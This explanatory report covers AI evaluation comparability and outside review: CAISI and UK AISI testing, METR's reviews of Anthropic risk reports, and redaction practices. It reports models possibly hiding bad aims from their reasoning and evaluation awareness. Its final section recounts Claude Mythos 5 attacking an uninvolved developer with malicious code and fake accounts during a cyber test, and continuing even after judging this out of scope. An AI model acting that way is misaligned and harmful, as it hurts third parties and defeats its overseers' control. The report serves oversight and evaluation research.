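The most direct way to remove differences in setup is for one organisation to test every model. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) did this with V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and several American models. DeepSeek reported that V4 performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

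CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them by their results. It gave the models the same scaffold and token budgets on agent tasks, and included two tests whose questions were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running V4 properly. Although that score could be reproduced, DeepSeek's choice of tests could still have given too favourable a picture.

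The table shows CAISI's results for V4 and Opus 4.6. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally, which produces the weights in the last column.

| Benchmark | Field | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 46% | 32% | 20% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% | 10% |
| PortBench | Software | 60% | 44% | 10% |
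| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% | 10% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% | 20% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% | 6.7% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 95% | 96% | 6.7% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 94% | 96% | 6.7% |

To combine these results, CAISI used an approach from educational testing called item response theory. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

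chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI converted the models' abilities to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800, so Opus should solve about three-quarters of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter on open models, object that the large gap is explained by three tests, CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which together carry half the weight in the table. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and estimated its results on the rest. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. Epoch AI's index, which also uses item response theory, puts the gap between open and closed models at three to seven months.

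The complaint about the estimated cyber score is fair, since a fifth of the weight depends on it. The complaint about PortBench is weaker, because DeepSeek couldn't have trained V4 on questions it had never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of older benchmark data, found that the gap between open and closed models was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Some of its "private" tests were not fully private, and they may have measured different skills, but the finding points in the same direction as CAISI's result.

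CAISI's confidence interval for V4, 28 points either way, doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks or their weights. The eight-month estimate is therefore much less certain than it looks, although both CAISI and Epoch found V4's group of models behind. CAISI is also a US agency comparing American models with a Chinese competitor, so confirmation from elsewhere would be valuable.

Brand and Lambert also criticise CAISI and Epoch for using simple standard scaffolds instead of the products that developers train their models to work in. They want testers to use each model's preferred scaffold and prompts, but they disagree about what this would reveal, as Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run both the company's setup and a standard one and publish both scores at launch. This would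 show how much of a gap comes from the scaffold, but it would require a second round of testing.

Using one evaluator for several models doesn't make its scores comparable with those from other evaluators. CAISI warns that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. Comparing CAISI's score for V4 with the score a competitor reports for its own model would therefore put V4 at a disadvantage.

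Independent testing isn't always necessary. Epoch AI compared its GPQA Diamond results with published scores for one model from each of eight developers and found no significant differences, with the largest gap being 2.8 points. However, Epoch's standard errors were about 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed an exaggeration of three or four points. On a simple question-and-answer test, a developer's score is probably a reasonable substitute for an independent one if the reader is interested in a gap much larger than a few points.

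### Joint tests and shared guidance

Governments can also test a model together. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their findings on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models. On ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Google's V8 software, the strongest models gained full control of the target on 20 tasks on average, and K3 on none. By the Wilson method, K3's score of zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8.6%. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step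 28.5.

The evidence that K3 was better than GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, is less conclusive. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. If the two models' results on the 41 tasks are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that 8-point gap could be as large as 19 points. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce it. K3 also got further in the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, so K3 ranked higher on both tests.

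UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Removing the safeguards was the right choice for measuring maximum ability, but it doesn't show which model would help an ordinary user most, because the public versions of the American models still have them. The institutes also published one combined set of results, so readers can't tell whether each institute would have reached the same scores alone.

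The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of government institutes, is trying to make separate tests more comparable. *Best Practice*, its ten members' July 2026 guidance, distinguishes between grading answers and generating them. Under the guidance, testers should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but the prompts and settings that produce the answers may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. Two institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still get different scores, but a reader would know to check the prompts and settings for the reason.

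The guidance also addresses testers who adjust their prompts until a model does well and then report the score on the same questions. It recommends dividing the questions into separate groups: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. These shares are only a starting point, and on a small benchmark they would make the final score less precise. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the final group would have between 40 and 59. At a score of 80%, the margin of error would be about 11 points with 50 questions, compared with 5.6 for the full set.

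Institutes hope the shared guidance will make their results easier to compare, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators and doesn't oblige developers to change anything. Network members plan to cover tests of AI agents next.

### Hidden questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can make one model look better than another merely because its developer collected more of the internet. ISED therefore recommends that testers hold back some of their questions. If a model scores 80% on the public part and 60% on an equally difficult hidden part, contamination is a likely explanation. A small hidden part may not keep the comparison uncontaminated, because developers can train on similar questions generated from the public ones.

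NIST launched a programme based on hidden data in July 2026, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models voluntarily, and NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metric. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all of which require a model to interpret images:

- controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials)
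- checking variations in human genomes (10,000 trials)
- recognising public safety events (3,000 trials)

NIST publishes results for every model submitted, so developers can't hide a bad score after entering, but they can stay out if they expect one. NIST (2026) launched the programme with results from only one model and plans to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tests. NIST will report uncertainty alongside each score. None of the three initial tests measures a dangerous capability, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks.

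Hiding the questions also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Faulty questions like those in FrontierMath could remain in a hidden test for years. Someone independent of both the test's creators and the model developers should therefore check a sample of the questions.

Test questions may not stay secret. The version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used is "semi-private", meaning a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks. Each new test of a model on a company's own servers can expose the tasks again.

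### Run logs and Evaluation Cards

A reader needs the record of each run to compare models question by question or find out why two testers disagree. Inspect, testing software from UK AISI, creates these records automatically. Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question and displays them in Inspect's log viewer, so readers can check whether a model gave a wrong answer or the grader misread a right one.

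Testing programs store their records in different formats, so combining them is slow. Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public collection for evaluation results. Reuel and colleagues explain that it has converters for Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness, and it can hold both total scores and results for individual questions. It also has fields for the temperature, the maximum answer length, the prompt and the tester's relationship with the developer.

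A common format makes differences in setup visible, but it doesn't remove them or supply settings that nobody recorded. For tests of dangerous capabilities, public logs would reveal the questions and possibly harmful answers, so outsiders would have to rely on redacted logs or on someone with private access.

Evaluation Cards, the reporting scheme whose database showed how rarely these settings are available, builds on Every Eval Ever. In this scheme, Reuel and colleagues trace each score through up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a collection that combines several benchmarks, the benchmark itself, a subset of its questions, and the metric. For example, they would trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions in MATH-500, as reported in a collection from the testing company Artificial Analysis. If another developer's "MATH" score covered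 easier questions, the two scores would have different paths.

The scheme also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only one party has reported, and conflicting scores. Policy readers can choose a plain-language view, which uses a sentence to explain that a prompt is missing instead of showing an empty technical field. The scheme gives no overall grade, so readers must still decide whether a missing setting matters.

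The scheme's warning about disagreement can miss real differences because its 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. On a test with 10,000 questions, a two-point gap between models scoring around 85% would be statistically significant, but the scheme wouldn't flag it. Readers should treat the warning as a reason to check the settings and calculate statistical significance themselves.

### Checking two scores from two developers

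A policy reader who has one score from each of two developers can work through the following checks in order.

1. **Is a ranking necessary?** If every model above a threshold needs the same safeguards, compare each score with the threshold and ignore the gap between them.
2. **Did both models take the same test?** Check the version, the questions included, the answer format and the metric.
3. **Were the models in the same condition?** Check whether each score belongs to the released version, which safeguards were active, and how the developer counted refusals.
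4. **Did the developers try equally hard?** Check the scaffold, tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and tokens.
5. **Did they mark the answers in the same way?** Check who or what graded them and whether anyone compared the grades with experts' marks.
6. **Could chance explain the gap?** Divide 140 by the square root of the number of questions. A gap smaller than the result, in percentage points, may be due to luck.

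The last rule gives a margin of 14 points for 100 questions and 4.4 points for 1,000. It is deliberately cautious because it assumes separate samples and scores near 50%. Question-by-question results, or scores near 0% or 100%, can justify a smaller margin. The margin should be larger if the questions come in related groups.

A reader should not rank the models if the answer to any of checks 2 to 5 is "no" or "unknown", unless the difference clearly worked against the model that scored higher. For example, a model that scored 60% with a single attempt still did better than one that scored 50% with five. Otherwise, the reader should ask the developers for the missing details or look for an outside tester that ran both models. Until then, a briefing should list the models as "not comparable", which does not mean they are equal.

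The virology scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026 fail these checks. It isn't clear which version of Claude Mythos 5.1 was tested, and OpenAI counts refusals in two ways, which put GPT-6 Astra about 2 points behind Mythos or about 5 points ahead. Even if each model had answered 322 questions under identical conditions, the rule would require a gap of about 7.8 points. The scores can still help an official decide whether both models need strong biological safeguards, since all of them are far above both companies' expert baselines. To find out which model is better at virology, the official should ask SecureBio to run both under the same conditions.

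## Can outside reviewers stand in when evidence stays private?

Outside reviewers can partly stand in for evidence a developer keeps private. The non-profit METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and its questions led the company to correct an assurance about how it had trained a model. In November 2026 METR also revealed that Anthropic's private view of one risk was less certain than its published view. Readers could not have discovered either fact on their own. But they had to trust METR on much of its November assessment, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

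### Why developers withhold details

Publishing some evaluation details would help attackers. A troubleshooting question about growing a virus describes a procedure that failed, and the answer explains how to fix it, so the answer key may be more dangerous than the questions. A full record of a successful cybersecurity test can contain a working attack on software that people still use.

Publication can also spoil a test through contamination. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a 200-question test and has memorised the answers to 30 questions that leaked. It will score about 49% ((30 + 0.4 × 170) ÷ 200), and a reader could mistake the extra nine points for a new ability. Some documents include a "canary string", a unique code that lets developers find the document and remove it from their training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) ends with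 one, but the method only works if developers look for the code. Contamination is a good reason to hide questions and answers, but not the number of questions or how the testers marked them.

Developers also withhold trade secrets, such as how they filter their training data, and information that could speed up other developers. If a company publishes what made its research faster, competitors can copy it, and everyone may reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this concern justifies a redaction, because the same redaction also protects the company's profits.

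The case for keeping information private is much weaker for safety measures, which competitors ought to copy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, makes this point in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She explains that companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with each other privately, so they mainly learn about each other's work from what is public. The researchers she talks to read other companies' system cards and risk reports to learn what they do, but usually find too little practical detail.

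### Disclosure tiers and attestations

A developer can share evaluation details with selected people without publishing them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, has proposed three disclosure tiers for biological safety evaluations, with the most sensitive details going to the fewest people. Under such a scheme, everyone might see a virology test's scores and number of questions, vetted researchers might also see some sample questions, and only a few government specialists might see the hazardous answers. If the developer alone decided which researchers to vet, it could leave out its critics.

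ISED's advice to withhold some questions is compatible with its five minimum disclosures, because a tester could make all five without publishing any questions.

Under the STREAM standard, a third party's attestation can take the place of hazardous details omitted from a report. If the reviewer states only that they have read the omitted material, they confirm only that it exists. Readers also need to know whether the material supports the developer's conclusion, whether the developer refused any of the reviewer's requests, and who could change the reviewer's text.

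### METR's first review of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest public example of outsiders judging private evidence. The table lists five of them.

| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low | Opus 4 might hide bad aims without showing it in its written reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims were weak |
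| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| 20 October 2026 | Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Low, as a best guess | The report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" |
| 5 November 2026 | Models of July 2026 automating research | Low | The models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The first report was a trial run for reports that Anthropic expected its own safety framework to require. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report alongside an internal review and a review by METR.

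METR started work on 20 August 2025. It had the full report, a version with Anthropic's planned redactions, the internal review, and unpublished samples from earlier tests. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on, including whether anyone had trained the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such training could teach a model to stop writing down its bad intentions while still having them.

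Anthropic first answered that the amount of this training pressure had been negligible. METR's request for details prompted the company to look further into information it already had. It found that the amount might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

METR could check some answers better than others. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the completed checklist, to see whether they would give the same answers. By publication it had interviewed only one, and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, a measure that compares models by both the computing power and the quality of the methods used to develop them. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

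Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions as well as the report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found that the redactions were small and reasonable and that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. It also recommended summarising some redacted evidence about differences in capability between models. In the final version, Anthropic told readers what kind of evidence it had shared with METR on this point.

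A non-disclosure agreement let Anthropic review METR's text before publication, but Anthropic made no changes. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with the report, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original problems, although some issues in the final list were new.

### The reviews of March and May 2026

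In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the revised 3 March version. METR recommended reading the first, which covers the report as METR originally received it. This is good practice, because readers who saw only a review of the corrected report would not know how much correction it had needed.

METR had again seen an unredacted report and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, which evaluation awareness might have weakened. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so it suspected they had missed more.

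METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This kind of evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. METR's agreement is therefore better evidence that the model was safe in March than that Anthropic's report justified releasing it.

The May review covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development, which deals with the danger of AI taking over research, including the work of building better AI. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, partly based on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, poorly framed questions and answer options that weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

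METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. As in March, METR published reviews of both the original report and a revised version, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision.

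The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. As with summaries under California's SB 53, a developer can keep evidence from the public by leaving it out of the report instead of redacting it, and a reviewer assigned to check redactions would miss the omission.

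### The October 2026 review

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from ai.rud.is, notes that in the 186-page report the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low".

In its review of that part, published on 20 October, METR agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mostly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. It also found that some examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Findings like this are the most useful kind a reviewer with private access can offer, because readers of the public report would otherwise have been too optimistic about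 the monitoring.

According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the terms allowed Anthropic to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, mostly to the wording, and changed none of its conclusions. The review was fairly light, because METR based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

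The terms for later work had already changed by then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

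### The threshold for automated research

One capability threshold in Anthropic's safety framework serves as an early warning of AI dramatically speeding up AI research. A company that passes it could develop dangerous models much faster than outsiders expect. On 5 November, METR published two documents on the subject, a review of the relevant section of the August risk report and its own assessment.

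In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

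The estimate is so close to the threshold that its uncertainty matters more than its exact value. Suppose the typical error is 0.2 and is equally likely in either direction. An estimate of 1.97 then leaves about a 44% chance that the true factor is above 2. If the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, as Anthropic believed, the chance is lower, but still much higher than "not yet" suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

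For its own assessment, METR had about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which METR estimates has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval excludes uncertainty about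 how to do the analysis, and other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. This share matters more for the future than the speed itself, because if better AI is the main cause, each new model could speed up work on the next. An increase due to hiring would be less likely to sustain itself in this way. But the estimate is subjective, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence behind it.

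### What Anthropic redacted in November

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

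METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine and dispute METR's benchmark analysis, but not its evidence on whether the acceleration will continue. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

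Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought the missing material had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. That concern is reasonable for information such as which methods improved training. It is harder to assess for something like a forecast, since outsiders can't tell how much a competitor would learn from it. In 2025, METR had judged that Anthropic's redactions struck a reasonable balance. This time, as Brinsa points out, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

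The two autumn reviews show that a developer's formal powers don't reliably predict how much it removes. Anthropic could have blocked the October review entirely but removed nothing, then removed most of the key evidence from the November review. This was probably because METR had seen far more in November, including internal research data, and wanted to publish what it had seen. Deeper access can therefore make a reviewer's conclusion better informed but harder for others to check, so readers need a redaction statement as well as the terms of the agreement.

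On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Under its framework, the threshold applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The announcement came five days after METR's review, but the timing doesn't show that the review led to it. Anthropic had more evidence than METR, including its own forecasts, and may have been about to reach this decision anyway.

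Other readers of METR's assessment went further than METR did. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Cotra, who thought that the threshold had already been crossed. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary for getting the report at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

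### One report on four companies

METR worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which examined the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence. METR gave each company a private report, and the company then approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose in the public report. The companies had no editorial control, according to the METR posts collected in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

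A company can still influence a report on these terms by choosing what to approve. Suppose METR has six reassuring facts about a company and four worrying ones, and the company approves only the reassuring six. METR can base its conclusion on all ten, so its conclusion will look harsher than the published evidence supports. A careful reader might infer that worrying evidence is missing, but a casual one may decide that METR was unfair. A statement about redactions helps because it lets METR say that missing evidence affected its conclusion without revealing that evidence.

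Reviewing four companies at once also makes it harder for any one of them to pick a reviewer whose methods suit it, because the same team examines its competitors. If three companies approve a detail for publication and the fourth refuses, METR and the other companies have grounds to ask why the fourth considers it so sensitive.

METR had less control over its summary of a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. It drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text before METR approved it (METR, 2026). METR worked mainly from information Anthropic provided, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model, half the minimum that the EU's Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. METR disclosed all of this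 at the top of its own page, so readers can at least take it into account.

In just over a year, METR's agreements with Anthropic have at different times allowed a full veto, a right to edit, a right to redact and a pre-publication check. The word "independent" could describe any of these reviews, so a reader has to find each review's note on terms to know what it meant.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum levels of independence, access and transparency for outside evaluations. Evaluators that insist on the same minimum are in a stronger position than one that negotiates alone, because a developer can't get weaker terms by going to another evaluator in the group. The standard won't help if the developer hires an evaluator that doesn't follow it.

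This kind of transparency matters most when the findings are unwelcome. For example, SecureBio published its unflattering refusal results for GPT-5.6 Sol even though it depended on OpenAI for early access.

### Is METR independent enough?

The bluntest criticism of METR's role came in September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which can take away any authority METR has.

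METR does not take payment for its reviews, which reduces the most obvious financial conflict of interest, the incentive to please a paying client. For the November assessment, Anthropic gave METR only free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. But unpaid reviewers have to find money elsewhere, which limits how many people they can employ, so refusing payment may worsen the staffing problem that Gyges describes.

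Personal connections are harder to remove. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges believes that METR as an organisation would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if the staff involved had to be as independent as financial auditors. During the November assessment, one member of the team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure is reassuring about METR's honesty, but it also confirms that Anthropic is a possible employer for the people who review it.

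Anthropic has published criteria for its evaluators, including expertise and having no equity in the company under review. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others. Having several evaluators makes it matter less if one is too friendly to the company, but Anthropic still chooses them all.

An endorsement from a strict reviewer is stronger evidence than the same endorsement from a friendly one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks a developer's claim of low risk has an 80% chance of being right. Both reviewers would endorse 95% of correct claims, but the strict one would endorse only 20% of wrong claims and the friendly one 80%.

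| Reviewer who endorses the claim | Calculation | Chance that the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20) | 95% |
| Friendly | 0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) | 83% |

Readers learn little from a friendly reviewer's endorsement. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk level in all five reviews, but it could have done so either because Anthropic was right every time or because METR was reluctant to disagree. METR's criticisms are better evidence that it was strict, since a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have called its report far from adequate, or pointed out that its public wording made a threshold look further away than it was.

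METR's reasons for agreeing are more worrying than the agreement. In March and May it relied partly on what had happened since the model's release, and in October mainly on the limits of the models' abilities. As models improve, the second reason will weaken, and the argument will have to rely more on Anthropic's evidence about its safeguards and training, which METR found inadequate.

Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't send its supervisor away, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving models and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion and could only report that the check had been dropped. METR also notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Disclosing this pressure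 doesn't remove it. Removing it would require someone other than the developer to guarantee access, for example through a law.

### How far should the public rely on a reviewer's judgement?

Cotra argued in September that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing would also make it easier to see which evaluators are competent, and harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones.

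By that standard, the November assessment falls well short. Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's August report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, describes its methods but omits the prompts and code, yet she thinks a careful reader could interpret the events about as well as she could. The November assessment omits evidence about bottlenecks, so nobody outside METR and Anthropic could interpret that evidence for themselves.

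Without METR's judgement to rely on in November, the public would probably have had no outside assessment, since Anthropic would not have shown the data to a reviewer who was free to publish it. The public gained a good deal by learning that an outside team with deep access considered the acceleration real, how uncertain that team was, and that Anthropic's private report allowed for a factor above two. The assessment is less useful to an official who wants to base a rule on the 80% figure, because both the official and a company that disputes the figure may be unable to cite the evidence behind it.

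A second reviewer could check METR's judgement without anything more being published. A government institute or another evaluator could read the same private evidence and write its own conclusion before seeing METR's. If the two disagreed, the public would know that the evidence was open to interpretation. Agreement would make it less likely that the conclusion came from one team's mistake. Congress could play a similar role if it followed Mowshowitz's suggestion and demanded the full report.

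Anthropic could also publish the redacted material later, on a fixed date perhaps a year after the review. Information about how a company sped up its research in 2026 should be worth less to competitors once they have made similar advances. Publication would let other scientists check whether METR had read the evidence correctly, and give readers a record for judging METR's next report. This wouldn't suit details that help attackers, which can remain dangerous for much longer.

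Each additional reviewer is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A small non-profit that holds the secrets of four leading AI companies is an attractive target, and a developer can reasonably insist on strong security before it shares its secrets. The risk of leaks is also a reason to have a few well-protected reviewers read the evidence on the developer's own systems. METR's team at Anthropic now does this as part of its work, using hardware and office space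 that the company provides.

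## Can a fully reported evaluation still mislead?

A developer could publish every detail STREAM requires, show the hazardous material to a strict reviewer, and still leave readers with a wrong idea of what its model can do. The test may measure the wrong thing or be too easy. The model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, or someone may later get it to do more than the testers did.

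### Tests that measure something else

A test is valid if its score reflects the ability readers care about. Suppose a model gives correct advice on 80% of laboratory troubleshooting questions. If a real procedure can go wrong at ten separate points, the model will give correct advice at all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). But a person in a laboratory can notice that bad advice hasn't worked and ask again, so the chance of success could be well above 11%. A reader with a perfect description of the questions still couldn't tell which effect matters more.

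The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a large gap between models' answers and their actions when it investigated an incident in its own testing. In late July 2026, AISI gave several models simulated computer networks to break into, with access to the real internet. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software developer unconnected to the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to the developer's project and used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer never approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

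In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers made up to 16 edits to this summary, each adding evidence that the developer was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

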